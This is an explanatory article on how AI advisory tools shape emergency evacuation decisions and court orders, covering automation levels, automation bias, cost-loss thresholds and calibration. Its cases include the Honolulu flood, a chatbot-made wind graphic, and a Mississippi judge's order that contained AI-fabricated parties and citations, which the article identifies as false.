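# AI advice in emergencies and the accountability of those who act on it

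## Advice, orders and the authority to act in an emergency

Emergency management covers preparing for, responding to and recovering from disasters such as floods, wildfires and storms. Officials often have to decide quickly, and on poor information, whether to clear a town, close a road or open a shelter. Software has helped with these decisions for decades, mostly by collecting readings and drawing maps, and some newer products also recommend a course of action. A similar change has happened in courts, where judges in many places now see a computed risk score when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial.

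An advisory system is software that recommends an action to a person who has the authority to take it. Here, a "prompt" means the recommendation as that person sees it on a screen or phone, not the text a user types into a chatbot. An order is a binding instruction issued under legal authority, such as an evacuation order or a court order, and the decision-maker is the person legally entitled to issue or refuse it. A prompt has no legal force of its own, but it has consequences when a decision-maker turns it into an order or when the system's designers have arranged for it to take effect without one.

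### From data to order

Seven steps usually connect a sensor to a family leaving its house: data, estimate, recommendation, display, human decision, order and public response. In a hypothetical flood, a gauge shows a stream at 24 feet, and a model calculates that the water will pass the 28-foot flood level within forty minutes. Other software converts that estimate into advice to evacuate the low-lying streets now. The advice appears on a screen, perhaps in red or beside a button. An official accepts it, rejects it or waits. If the official accepts it, an order goes out, and residents leave or stay.

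The estimate of what the river will do can prove right or wrong. The recommendation to evacuate also depends on a judgment, which is easy to overlook, about how much risk justifies moving people out of their homes at night. Somebody made that judgment when they set up the software.

When a flood struck Oʻahu's North Shore on the night of 19 March 2026, officials in the emergency operations center were monitoring a stream gauge near Otake Camp, a settlement in Waialua, but had still issued no evacuation order at midnight. Civil Beat's *Flying blind* (2026) reports that the stream was about 24 feet deep at 11 p.m., reached its flood level of 28 feet by 11:40 and stood above 30 feet by midnight. A week earlier the city had evacuated the camp when the water hit 29 feet. Officials lacked other data this time because a weather radar on Molokaʻi had been out of service for a week, and the mayor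 had heard a forecast of two to three inches of rain. But they did have the gauge reading, which mattered most. Randal Collins, the director of Honolulu's emergency management department, accepted responsibility for the night's decisions and said the reading "didn't raise as many alarm bells as maybe we wish it had". Communication with residents was weak too. Flash-flood warnings sounded on phones across the northern half of the island, but only about 11% of Oʻahu's population had signed up for the city's own text alerts.

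Each step between advice and evacuation takes time, and evacuation planners count backwards from the moment of danger. BC Wildfire Service's *Evacuation process* (2024) sets out the formula used by British Columbia's emergency ministry. It adds up the time needed to process paperwork, mobilize the staff who notify residents, notify the residents and move them, then adds 120 minutes for contingencies. With made-up values of 30, 30, 60 and 180 minutes, the announcement has to come seven hours before the fire arrives. The formula has no separate term for the time an official spends considering a recommendation, so that time presumably comes out of the contingency. But an order that comes too early puts people through needless hardship and, the service warns, makes them less likely to leave quickly the next time.

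### Who may issue an order

The *National Wildfire Evacuation Planning Guidance* from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) distinguishes an evacuation order, which directs people to leave immediately because of imminent danger, from an evacuation warning, which tells residents that an order may follow. It also describes "decision points", criteria that support the choice to notify or evacuate. For example, a planner might decide in advance that if a fire crosses a certain ridge, the valley behind it should be evacuated. Fire-behavior models and weather forecasts can help planners set these points, so software may influence an evacuation well before anyone sees a prompt.

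Who may order an evacuation differs from place to place. An incident commander runs the response to a particular fire or flood. In British Columbia, the Wildfire Act empowers the wildfire service's incident commanders to evacuate people under immediate threat, which BC Wildfire Service calls a tactical evacuation. The service has no legal authority to order a strategic evacuation, the planned removal of people from an area at risk. Local governments and First Nations issue those orders, usually on the commander's recommendation, and only once a state of local emergency is in force. The commander therefore decides on tactical evacuations but only advises on strategic ones. The City of Colorado Springs gives its residents a simpler account, in which fire officials decide when and where to evacuate and police enforce the order.

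Emergency managers are the government officials in charge of disaster response and recovery. In the United States, state and local managers lead the initial response. They run operations centers, coordinate agencies and send alerts. Local law determines whether they may also order evacuations, and in many places they advise an elected official who holds that power.

Despite the title, a county judge in Texas is the elected head of a county's government and presides over its governing board, the commissioners court. Chapter 418 of the Texas Government Code makes the county judge the county's emergency management director, with power to declare a local disaster and order the evacuation of a threatened area. Mayors have corresponding powers in their cities. Some county judges also hear cases, mostly in smaller counties, and the office does not require a law degree. A county judge who orders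 an evacuation acts as an executive, not as a court. The office drew national attention after the Kerr County floods of July 2025.

A judge in the ordinary sense issues orders that bind particular people, such as an order to keep a defendant in jail until trial or one that bars a man from going near his former wife. The conditions can resemble those of an emergency, since a judge may have to rule on a temporary protection order within minutes, after hearing only one side. The advice then concerns what a person will do rather than what a river will do, and that person can contest it.

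These differences matter to anyone who buys an advisory system. A vendor who designs a screen for incident commanders may be showing the prompt to someone who, under local law, can only pass it on. The mayor or county judge who signs the order may never see the screen, and may not know that the commander's advice came from a computer.

### Degrees of automation

The FAA's *Automation* (2003), in a design standard for aviation systems, defines automation as a device independently performing a function that a human formerly carried out. A device can take over one function and leave the rest alone, so whether something is automated is rarely a yes-or-no question. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It separates four functions: acquiring information,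 analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. It describes the degree of automation with a ten-level scale that originated in earlier work by Sheridan and Verplank. The middle column below paraphrases the scale, and the evacuation examples are invented.

| Level | What the computer does | In an evacuation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help with the decision | The official works out alone which streets to clear |
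| 2 | Offers all the options | A list of every zone the official could clear |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Three zones at the top of the list |
| 4 | Suggests one | "Evacuate zone 4" |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | One press sends the order |
| 6 | Allows limited time for a veto, then acts | The order goes out in five minutes unless someone stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The official learns that zone 4 has its order |
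| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The official has to look it up |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it so decides | The official may never hear of it |
| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the person | No official takes part |

A single tool can sit high on the ladder for one function and low for another. For example, Freedman (2026), in *Emergency planners around the country are about to lose access...*, describes how officials use HURREVAC, a web-based hurricane tool that FEMA owns, to simulate storms, view likely storm surge and lay the forecast track over local maps. The software does a great deal of analysis, but its role is "information only" because the officials decide which parts of a community to evacuate. It still influences their decisions, because people who plan with a map tend to see the options the map shows.

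The most important boundary on the ladder is probably between levels 5 and 6. Up to level 5, the system takes no action if the official is asleep, busy or undecided, but from level 6 it goes ahead without a response. The no-response default is what happens when a decision-maker doesn't answer a prompt in time, and a designer can change it with a line of code while the screen looks almost the same. From level 7, the system acts without anyone's consent, though at level 7 a person still learns of the action and may be able to reverse it.

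### Two meanings of override

Engineers and lawyers both use the term "override", but they often mean opposite things by it. In a human override, a person rejects or reverses what the system recommends or does, as when a commander reads "evacuate zone 4" and decides not to evacuate it. In the opposite case, more clearly called system precedence, the system's output takes effect without the person's consent or against the person's choice. A sentence such as "the software includes an override" is therefore ambiguous unless the reader knows whether the person or the system prevails.

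Precedence is easy to recognize in its hard form, because the person has no say. In its softer forms, the person still formally has a choice but is steered toward one option.

A system's screen might open with "Issue order" already selected, so that the official can accept with one keystroke but has to search through a menu to refuse. The official still legally makes the decision, and the system still belongs at level 5, but a tired official who clicks through has done little more than fail to object.

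Two products with identical countdowns can give an official very different authority. If the order goes out automatically when the clock reaches zero, the system is at level 6 and the official has a veto. If the recommendation expires instead, the official keeps full control, though the countdown may still rush the decision.

If an official has to justify rejecting an AI recommendation, they can accept it with a click but must write a paragraph to reject it. Having that paragraph on file is a greater burden than the extra minute of typing. If the official rejects a flood warning and the flood comes, investigators will find a signed explanation of why the official ignored the warning, whereas an official who accepts bad advice leaves no such document.

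None of these devices is wrong in itself. A demand for reasons can catch a careless refusal, and a countdown may save lives when nobody is at the desk. The problem is an agency saying that a human decides in such a system, because that remains formally true even as the person's actual influence shrinks.

### Automation bias and its two errors

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and to discount evidence against it. It can occur even when the screen presents that output neutrally, and it leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on automated advice that is wrong. For example, a commander might evacuate the eastern streets because the screen shows a fire moving east, even though a crew on the ridge has radioed that it has turned. An omission error is failing to act because the system gave no warning, as when nobody checks the river because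 no alarm has sounded. Psychologists have produced both errors in experiments since the 1990s.

Grist's *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* describes a recent case that looks like a commission error. After Hurricane Isaias reached the Gulf Coast in 2026, a county emergency manager in Alabama asked a chatbot for a graphic and published it. The graphic, which showed where a "sting jet" of high winds might threaten the coast, was inaccurate. Laura Myers, who directs the Center for Advanced Public Safety at the University of Alabama, said the manager had wanted local people to focus on the risk to their county. Most emergency management agencies do not permit staff to use generative AI, but Myers and most other experts Grist consulted think the practice is already widespread. If so, some officials are getting advice from tools that no agency chose or tested.

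The Honolulu night is harder to classify. Officials saw a gauge rising and held back, partly because the forecast had been mild. This resembles an omission error, but there was no automated alarm whose silence could have reassured them, and people discounted warning signs long before they had software.

### Systems in use in 2026

Ladris Prime is the product that comes closest to computing an order. Ladris (2026), a San Francisco company, announced it in July as an "autonomous decision-support system" that takes in live incident data and continuously calculates a recommended sequence of evacuation orders. The word "autonomous" is confusing because, by the company's own account, an incident commander reviews and issues every action that Prime recommends, and the system neither acts independently nor communicates with field units. Apparently only the calculation is autonomous, which would put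 Prime at about level 4 for the choice of action.

All of this is the vendor's description. Prime is live with a small group of government partners, and the company is using their incidents and feedback to refine its models before a broader rollout for the 2027 fire season. In its announcement, Ladris gave no figures on how often the recommendations are right, how often commanders reject them or whether anyone has left home sooner because of them. The company serves nearly 100 agencies in eight states, but that number covers its whole business and is not evidence about Prime. An official who used the company's earlier planning software told The Colorado Springs Gazette that "there's no absolute when the incident presents itself" and that his department would rely on human experience and training in a real emergency.

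Honolulu's plan is more modest and begins with detection. In April, after the floods, the city's emergency management department said it had $1 million in federal money for early-detection software that would use existing rain and flood gauges and traffic cameras, according to Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *City urged to improve stream maintenance and emergency monitoring* (2026). The city council has also allocated $300,000 for a flood detection system. Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *Honolulu emergency managers want AI to help spot floods earlier* reports that Collins is confident a pilot will be running before the fiscal year ends in June. Machine learning would analyze the readings and flag emerging threats. Collins told the council that there would "always, always be a human element to this," and an official would verify every conclusion.

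The plan would automate the gathering and analysis of information but leave the choice of action to an official. It is uncertain whether this would have changed what happened on the night of 19 March. A flag might have made the Otake Camp reading harder to dismiss, and new gauges and cameras might have shown officials flooding that they could not see in the dark. But people who could act on the critical reading already had it, and the plan still relies on an official's judgment, the step that failed that night. Much will depend on what the official must do in response to a flag, and how quickly.

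Okmulgee County, Oklahoma, has bought a Genasys system that uses AI to help predict flooding and estimate the direction of a wildfire, according to KJRH's *Okmulgee County launching new emergency alert system*. Emergency managers then send the alerts to chosen locations. Researchers including Léonard Boussioux of the University of Washington are also working on how to choose a response. They predict how several fires would develop under different levels of suppression and compute where to send crews, though the work has not yet passed peer review, according to Axios' *AI's growing role in wildfire response* (2026).

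Nearly everyone involved promises that people will stay in control. The Markle Foundation's *New AIDE Report Charts a Path for Advancing Responsible Use of AI* (2026) refers to informing "human driven decision-making", and Jason Fallon, who heads wildland fire intelligence at the US Wildland Fire Service, told Axios that fire officials remain "in control of directing the strategy and action". The promise is compatible with any level from 1 to 5 and, on a generous reading, with the veto at level 6. Fallon's practical reason for it was that a model "only knows what we can provide to it", and that information might not include the fact that the residents at the end of a road have no vehicles and need help to get out.

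## How data become a recommendation on a screen

A stream gauge measures the height of the water at one point, but records nothing about the road that crosses the stream half a mile downstream or who lives nearby. Court tools start from records instead, which also have gaps. A file may show that a defendant missed a hearing but not that he was in hospital that day.

A predictive model turns such inputs into an estimate, such as an 8% chance that water will enter houses on the low streets within six hours. That figure leaves out how many gauges were reporting, how old their readings were and how far another reasonable model might differ. Software then compares the figure with a threshold. If the threshold is 5%, the official sees the same words, "Evacuate zone 4 now", whether the chance is 6% or 60%. The official sees the estimate and its uncertainty only if the designers choose to show them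 beside the advice.

Conditions also drop out when somebody shortens a forecast. Before Hurricane Isaias struck the Florida Panhandle on 9 October 2026, forecasters said that a storm surge of 6 to 9 feet was possible if the storm arrived at peak high tide. KJZZ's *Isaias pummels the Gulf Coast, and plows through Alabama* (2026) reports that it came ashore about two hours before high tide, with a surge of some 5 feet. The passage on the surge in Ynetnews' *First hurricane to hit US in two years* (2026) gave the same 6 to 9 feet but left out the tide. Software that reduces a forecast to one line can omit the same condition, and an official who reads only that line won't know that the height of the surge could depend so much on when the storm arrives.

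Emergency managers still have good reason to want software to condense this data. *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management* (Greenberg and Anderson, 2026) reports on workshops and interviews that Aspen Digital, a program of the Aspen Institute, held with 49 participants. The managers most often named situational awareness, meaning an accurate picture of what is happening, as their greatest challenge. Many of their systems cannot exchange data, so staff combine the information by hand, and some feared that they would misjudge a key indicator amid the noise. Tired staff working across several windows also discard information, as software does.

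### The cost-loss rule

How likely must a flood be before it makes sense to evacuate? Forecasters have a standard answer, the cost-loss rule. Let *p* be the probability of the flood, *C* the cost of acting and *L* the loss that acting avoids if the flood comes. An official who orders the evacuation incurs *C* whether or not the river rises. An official who holds back incurs nothing if it stays in its banks and *L* if it doesn't, so over many such nights holding back costs *p* × *L* on average. Acting is the cheaper choice when

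*C* < *p* × *L*, which is the same as *p* > *C*/*L*.

Damage that happens whether or not people evacuate, such as ruined houses, does not affect the comparison, so *L* covers mainly the deaths and injuries that an evacuation prevents.

Suppose an evacuation costs $2 million and avoids a loss of $40 million if a flood comes. The threshold for ordering one is 2/40, or 5%. If a county evacuates on twenty nights when the chance of a flood is exactly 5%, it spends $40 million and, on average, avoids one loss of $40 million. The county breaks even, and the 19 orders that prove unnecessary were still correct under the rule. On nights with a higher probability, fewer orders prove unnecessary, but an agency that uses these values has to accept many evacuations for floods that never come.

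The rule simplifies the decision by comparing acting now with never acting. An official can also wait an hour for a better forecast, but residents would then have an hour less to leave. If the order came so late that it avoided only half the loss, *L* would fall to $20 million and the threshold would rise to 10%. The rule also uses averages, and an elected official might reasonably give a small chance of many deaths more weight than averaging gives it.

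### The policy judgment inside the prompt

Someone has to decide whose costs count toward *C* and what value to put on a life in *L*, because river data can't determine either. A county that counts only buses and overtime might set *C* at $2 million, which gives a threshold of 5%. One that adds lost wages and the danger of moving nursing-home patients might set it at $4 million, which gives a threshold of 10%. On a night with an 8% chance of flooding, the first county's screen would show "evacuate" and the second county's would show nothing, although both had the same forecast.

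A threshold implies a ratio between *C* and *L*, even if the vendor never wrote either down. At a threshold of 5%, one avoidable loss counts as much as twenty evacuations. The official who sees the prompt may not realize that it depends on a trade-off a product team made months earlier, as well as on the danger.

Officials can leave the trade-off just as obscure without software. After the July 2025 floods, Kerr County, Texas, gained half a dozen sirens along the Guadalupe River. Almost a year after the floods, local officials had not said what rainfall or river level would trigger the sirens, according to Texas Public Radio's *Kerr County has new flood sirens*. Shorey Harmon, the county's emergency management coordinator, said he would decide from National Weather Service reports and gauge readings, and that the exact protocols were a "work in progress".

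Some forecasts include a margin of safety before they reach an advisory system. The hurricane threat maps described in the National Weather Service's *Multi State Coordination and Embedded Support for State and Federal Partners* allow for forecast error and show a "reasonable worst-case scenario". A developer who treated such a map as showing the most likely outcome, then set a low threshold for recommending action, would count the same margin of safety twice.

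### Why most alarms can be false

The base rate is how often the feared event occurs in the situations the system monitors. When it is low, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. For example, a system might monitor a river over 20,000 periods, 100 of which bring a flood. If it raises an alarm before 90% of the floods and in 2% of the periods without one, it produces 90 correct alarms and 398 false ones.

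| | Flood | No flood | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 398 | 488 |
| No alarm | 10 | 19,502 | 19,512 |
| Total | 100 | 19,900 | 20,000 |

Only 90 of the 488 alarms, about 18%, precede a flood, because the 2% applies to 19,900 quiet periods and the 90% to just 100 floods. Some people use "false-alarm rate" for the 2% of quiet periods that set off an alarm, and others use it for the 82% of alarms that turn out to be false, so a buyer should find out which one a vendor means. Accuracy is even less helpful. This system classifies about 98% of periods correctly, but a system that never raised an alarm would score 99.5%.

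An 18% chance of a flood is still well above the 5% threshold. With the earlier values, evacuating at every alarm would cost $976 million and avoid $3.6 billion in losses, so the county should act on the alarms even though four in five are false. (If false alarms make residents slower to leave, *C* should include part of the cost of that delay.) But if the vendor sold the same detector, with the same error rates, to a town on a calmer river with 10 floods in 20,000 periods, it would raise about 409 alarms, of which 9, or roughly 2%, would be true. That is below the threshold, so an official there should not evacuate on the alarm alone.

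The absence of an alarm is also informative. In the first town, a flood follows only about one in 1,950 periods without an alarm, which is reassuring. But the system still misses 10 floods, and people can make omission errors in those cases.

### Calibration

The cost-loss rule works only if the system's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that events happen as often as it estimates. Of 1,000 periods to which it gives a 5% chance of flooding, about 50 should have floods. If only 20 do, officials who follow the 5% threshold will spend $2 million on each evacuation to avoid an average of $800,000 in losses. The system can also underestimate the risk. If it gives 4% on nights when the real chance is 10%, no prompt appears, and not evacuating leads to an average of $4 million in avoidable losses.

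Calibration is not enough by itself. A system that gave 0.5% for every period in the first town would be perfectly calibrated but useless, since it would never separate a dangerous night from a dry one. Another system may rank nights correctly from safest to most dangerous but give percentages that are all too high. It would still help someone decide which creek to check first, but applying a 5% threshold to its percentages would flag too many nights.

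Checking calibration requires many events, and disasters are rare. If each period in the example is a day, the table covers about 55 years. A vendor can pool records from many rivers to get more floods, but this assumes that the rivers behave alike. The estimates for one steep creek may be too low even if the average figures are good.

### Missing, stale and unfamiliar data

Some failures happen before the model calculates anything. On the night of the Kerr County floods, the National Weather Service sent out serious flash-flood warnings, but there were no working stream gauges near Camp Mystic, where 27 campers and counselors and the camp's co-owner died. Texas Public Radio reports that the river authority's old warning system had fallen into disrepair long before. A year after the floods, the county had nine gauges on the Guadalupe, including one on the North Fork and one on the South Fork,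 which together run for more than 40 miles. The authority hoped to triple the number if it found the money. A model cannot make up for readings that were never taken, and if a map leaves an unmonitored stream blank, the stream can look much like a calm one.

Disasters also cut the supply of data when it is most needed. *AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (Jensen, Riposo and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research organization RAND, identified 1,179 AI products that might serve emergency managers. Most need continuing data inputs and a constant internet connection. The study describes the products on the market but does not test how well they work.

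When a connection drops, a screen may go on showing advice based on old inputs. The approach of Isaias shows how quickly those inputs can become outdated. Early on the Friday of landfall, the National Hurricane Center expected the storm to "likely still be a major hurricane when it reaches the coast", as Ynetnews reported, which means Category 3 or above. By 8:30 that evening it was a Category 2 storm with winds of 105 mph. The forecast wasn't necessarily bad, since "likely" allows for the other outcome and a single storm can't show whether a forecaster is calibrated. But a system still running on the morning's advisory would have recommended action for a major hurricane after the storm had weakened. Old data can also understate the danger, as they did for officials on Oʻahu in March, when a river had already risen higher than a mild rainfall forecast suggested.

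Models also do badly on events unlike those in their training data. Grist reports that a few weeks after the 2017 Thomas Fire, heavy rain in Montecito, California, set off a mudslide that killed 23 people. A hypothetical model fitted to earlier storms there would have learned how the slopes behaved when covered in vegetation, and it could have underestimated the mudslide risk with no indication of a problem. An official who remembered the fire would have had good reason to reject the estimate.

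### Predictive models and chatbots

A predictive model returns a number that people can later compare with what the river did. A chatbot responds to requests with text, and often images, using a large language model, which generates likely sequences of words from patterns in its training data. It can produce a convincing flood map that is not based on any gauge readings. If developers connect it to live forecasts, it may reproduce the official figures accurately, but the map looks much the same with or without that connection. Such maps also rarely include probabilities, without which nobody can check their calibration.

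Chatbots are better suited to wording a message. Grist gave Jeannette Sutton, a disaster researcher at the University at Albany, a New Mexico county's alert about flooding on the San Juan River, which did not identify the sender or the location of the flooding. A model from EM1, a startup that draws on Sutton's research, rewrote the alert in a few seconds. The new version named the county, warned people not to walk or drive through floodwater, and left blanks for the location, the evacuation area and the source of updates. The blanks are its best feature, because a program that filled them with plausible place names would have produced a more polished but far more dangerous alert. EM1 has contracts with around a hundred agencies and school districts, but none of them yet uses the software to automate its extreme-weather alerts.

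Greenberg and Anderson report that one expert in the Aspen Digital workshops suggested a manager could give an AI tool the emergency plan and the latest situation report, then ask it for the day's critical tasks. The tool would then go from data to recommendation in one step. Any weighing of costs against losses would happen inside the model, where no county official could inspect or change it.

### The Isaias wind graphic

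The Alabama manager's chatbot graphic reached the public without passing through most of those steps. The available account is second-hand. A meteorologist told Laura Myers about the graphic, and she told Grist, which names neither the county nor the chatbot. The graphic used the term "sting jet", which meteorologists generally use for a narrow stream of violent wind that descends inside certain storms outside the tropics. Isaias did become a post-tropical storm, but only hours after landfall. It had come ashore east of Alabama, near Destin, Florida, and wind shear had pushed its deepest thunderstorms east of the center, according to WWNO's *Isaias makes landfall as Category 2 hurricane near Destin; widespread impacts continue* (2026). These facts don't establish exactly what the graphic got wrong.

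According to Myers, the manager wanted to make a point about his county, and the chatbot "did what he wanted it to do". He seems to have started with the message and asked for a picture to support it, so the picture didn't depend on an estimate that could have come out too low to meet a threshold. An ordinary forecast is valuable largely because it may not support what the person asking for it wants to say.

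Trained forecasters have made a related mistake. *‘Whata Bod’* (Mellen, 2026) reported that in January 2026 a National Weather Service office posted a wind forecast for Camas Prairie, Idaho, on a map with invented towns. According to The Spokesman-Review, the agency said that a local office had used AI to create the base map, which displayed illegible city names. The agency replaced the post with a corrected version. It does not commonly use AI for public-facing content but does not prohibit it.

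The Idaho error was probably the less dangerous of the two. Anyone living nearby could see that the towns did not exist, and the wind forecast itself may have been sound. A misplaced band of wind is harder to catch because it takes a meteorologist to notice it, and county emergency managers usually aren't meteorologists.

### How many emergency managers use chatbots

There seems to be no reliable count of how many emergency managers use chatbots. In the Aspen Digital workshops, participants mentioned chatbots and similar tools more often than any other kind of AI. They used them for tasks such as research, translation, note-taking and drafting plans for the next stage of a response. One official, the only emergency manager in his jurisdiction, uses them at night to research the plans he writes during the day. Some participants had an approved tool, while others, or their staff, used personal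 accounts. Greenberg and Anderson give no percentage, and people who attend workshops on AI are probably more interested in it than their colleagues.

Argonne National Laboratory's *Emergency Management Organizational Structures, Staffing, and Capacity Study* (2025), which Jensen and colleagues draw on, found that AI was the least accessible of eight technologies for both state and local offices. Among local offices in rural areas and in places with fewer than 50,000 people, 39% said they could not get access to it. Those answers are more than a year old and may not capture employees who use free chatbots on their phones. Verizon (2026) found that nearly 32% of public safety personnel used AI daily, almost three times the share a year earlier. That figure covers AI of every kind and a much wider group than emergency managers, and Verizon sells communications services to public safety agencies.

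Private use of AI may be common despite official bans and low access figures. Sutton told Grist that managers often come to her training sessions with high-quality alerts they drafted in seconds with ChatGPT or Gemini. Rob Dale, who runs emergency management in Ingham County, Michigan, has drafted practice alerts with AI and would let a chatbot write a real one, as long as he decided whether to send it.

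Dale's safeguard depends on who is checking, and he is a former meteorologist. Managers in the workshops worried that less experienced staff would miss a chatbot's errors and base recommendations on them. More than half of local agencies have at most one full-time employee, so there may be no senior colleague to ask. Managers who used chatbots unofficially said they entered only public information because they did not fully understand how the companies store their data. That protects residents' privacy, but the chatbot then drafts its advice without the list of people who need help to leave.

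## A judge who issues an order on the screen's advice

Documented cases of a judge issuing an urgent order because an AI system advised it are hard to find, so the first example here is invented. In the closest real American cases, AI supplied text for a ruling. Judges in China reportedly had to explain themselves when they rejected a system's advice.

### An invented example: the duty judge at 2 a.m.

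A duty judge handles urgent requests while the courts are closed. At 2 a.m. her phone wakes her with a request for a temporary protection order. A woman says her former husband threatened her that evening, and she wants him kept away from the house. He doesn't know about the request. The screen shows a four-line summary and the words "Recommended: issue order" above a button. Pressing the button once signs the order and sends it to the police.

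The judge needs to know what "recommended" means. The system may have estimated that violence is likely in the next few days. Or it may have found that this request resembles others that judges granted, which predicts how judges rule rather than what the former husband will do. The legal question is different from both, and usually depends on whether the woman's sworn account shows an immediate danger.

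She also needs the material behind the summary, so she can check whether the woman's statement is sworn and describes the threat in her own words, and whether the police records belong to this man or to someone with the same name. If the system searched only one county's records, it would miss an earlier order from the next county. The judge might learn more from a five-minute call to the woman, or to the officer with her, than from anything on the screen.

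How often the system gives the same advice also matters. Suppose that 70% of these requests deserve an order, and that the system recommends one in 98% of the deserving cases and 90% of the others. Out of 1,000 requests, it would recommend 686 justified orders and 270 unjustified ones. A recommended order would then be justified about 72% of the time, barely more than the 70% the judge could have assumed before seeing the advice. Advice against an order would be rare but much more informative, because only about 32% of those requests would deserve one.

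Pressing the button may order more than the woman asked for. A standard form might stop the man from seeing his children or require him to hand over his guns. If software also wrote the findings of fact, the judge has to compare them with the woman's statement, because the judge adopts them by signing the order.

A mistaken refusal could lead to the woman's death, while a mistaken order might keep a man out of his home until a hearing some days later, so the judge may well be right to sign the order on weak evidence. But she should find out whether the software's threshold already accounts for that difference in harm. She also needs to know whether the request will wait for her, pass to a colleague or lapse if she puts the phone down to think.

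### The Mississippi restraining order

In the best-documented American case, both sides had lawyers. In April 2025 Mississippi passed House Bill 1193, which bars public schools and universities from requiring diversity training and from running diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs, and restricts teaching about a list of "divisive concepts". Teachers, students, parents and organizations sued in June, in *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*. On 20 July Henry Wingate, a federal district judge in Jackson, blocked the law with a temporary restraining order, a short-term order that keeps things as they are until a court can consider the dispute more fully.

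Much of the order was fictitious. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) reports what an appeals court later found. The order listed as plaintiffs 11 people and organizations that had never joined the case. *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026) names Mississippi Votes and the Mississippi Library Association among them. The order also listed as defendants two officials whom nobody had sued in those roles. It attributed four phrases to the law, including "critical race theory", that do not appear in the law's text. It relied on declarations from four people who, in the appeals court's words, "do not appear in the record at all and may not even exist".

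Perhaps the most serious invention was a claim that the law had already led three colleges or universities to cancel DEI programs. A party seeking a restraining order generally has to show that it will suffer irreparable harm without one, and cancelled programs would be strong evidence of harm. Unlike a false name in a list of plaintiffs, which is embarrassing, a false account of harm can support the decision itself.

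The state's lawyers pointed out the errors on 22 July. The next day the court replaced the order on the public docket with a corrected version, still dated 20 July. The state then asked the court to restore the original to the docket, marked as superseded. News From The States quotes the state's argument that everyone was entitled to "a complete and accurate record" for the appeal it expected. Wingate refused. ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties* reports that he relied on Rule 60(a) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which lets courts correct clerical mistakes and oversights, and noted that neither side had asked him to dissolve or modify the order.

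The corrected order cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, supposedly a 1974 decision of the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit. Reporters at Mississippi Today searched for the case in July 2025 and could not find it. They reported that either the case did not exist or the citation was wrong.

Wingate then granted a preliminary injunction in August, which could have kept the law blocked until the lawsuit ended. He wrote in the *Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Mississippi, 2025) that he had found "upon proof" that the law conflicted with the First Amendment. The injunction incorporated the corrected restraining order by reference, including its citation to *Cousins*, a case that the appeals court later confirmed does not exist.

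### The judge's explanation

Wingate explained how this happened only after Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to him on 6 October 2025 about the possible use of generative AI. Wingate (2025) replied on 21 October in a letter to the head of the courts' administrative office. He wrote that a law clerk, one of the lawyers who work for a judge, had used the AI tool Perplexity "strictly as a foundational drafting assistant" to pull together public information from the case docket. He said the clerk had not entered any confidential material.

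By this account, drafts in Wingate's chambers normally go through several levels of review, including a citation check, but the document put on the docket on 20 July was an early draft that had skipped them all. Wingate called the root cause "a lapse in human oversight". He wrote that he had removed the original from public view because people without lawyers might otherwise cite a flawed draft. He also explained that by "clerical" he had meant a failure to confirm information, not an error in the core legal reasoning. He said a second clerk would now independently review every draft before it reached him, and staff would print each cited case from the legal database Westlaw and attach it.

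Printing the cited cases is a good way to catch invented citations, because nobody can print a case that doesn't exist. It would not catch an invented witness or a false quotation from a statute. Someone has to check those against the case file.

The letter explains how the draft went out without the usual review but not whether Wingate himself read it first, so readers can't reconstruct what he saw and checked that day. It also doesn't mention *Cousins*, though Mississippi Today had reported the problem three months earlier. An early draft posted by accident could account for the errors in the first order, but the fictitious case was still in the version meant to correct them.

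Bloomberg Law's *Judges Admit to Using AI After Made-Up Rulings Called Out* (2025) reports that Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, sent a similar letter a day earlier and also attributed a faulty ruling to a staff member's use of AI. ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI* reports that a Georgia appeals court overturned a divorce decree after finding that the trial judge's order relied on fake case law. Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana appeals judge, told the magazine that he considers such errors worse than a lawyer's because a court can sanction a lawyer or dismiss the filing, but "when judges do it, it becomes the law".

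### The Fifth Circuit's ruling

The state appealed the injunction to the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit. Ten days before the hearing, the court told the lawyers to be ready to discuss whether the case should go to a different judge, "especially in light of the use of AI by the district court" (MyJoyOnline, *US appeals court considers reassigning case from judge over AI use*). At the hearing on 31 August 2026, one of the judges asked whether the panel could be confident that the made-up citations had not swayed the decision (Brewer, 2026, *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*).

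On 22 October, the panel threw out the injunction and directed the chief judge of the district to reassign the case. Judge Jerry Smith wrote the opinion, and Judge Kurt Engelhardt joined it. Judge Catharina Haynes joined only the final paragraph, which contains the result, and not the criticism of Wingate.

*Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026), a post on the conservative blog Hot Air, quotes Smith calling the proceedings "a botch job" and accusing Wingate of issuing "sloppy edicts based on falsehoods and fabrications". Smith also objected that Wingate had dismissed the invented claims as irrelevant to his reasoning without explaining why he had included them.

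Smith's reasons for changing the judge had more to do with Wingate's response to the errors than with the clerk's software. The test for reassignment includes, among other things, whether a judge would have substantial difficulty setting aside views based on mistaken findings. Wingate had deleted the invented facts and left the order standing without explaining why the remaining facts were enough. National Law Review's *Legal Analysis So Poor That It Hardly Deserves the Label* (2026) reproduces Smith's further argument that, after so much embarrassment, a judge might understandably want to prove his first view right. The same could be true of anyone who has publicly adopted a machine's mistake, including an emergency manager.

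The AI errors were only part of the reason the injunction was overturned. Smith also found that Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedent and accepted the plaintiffs' claims while barely considering the state's arguments. Those are ordinary grounds for reversal, and they might have been enough even if every citation had been real. The panel did not decide whether the law is constitutional, and it imposed no sanction.

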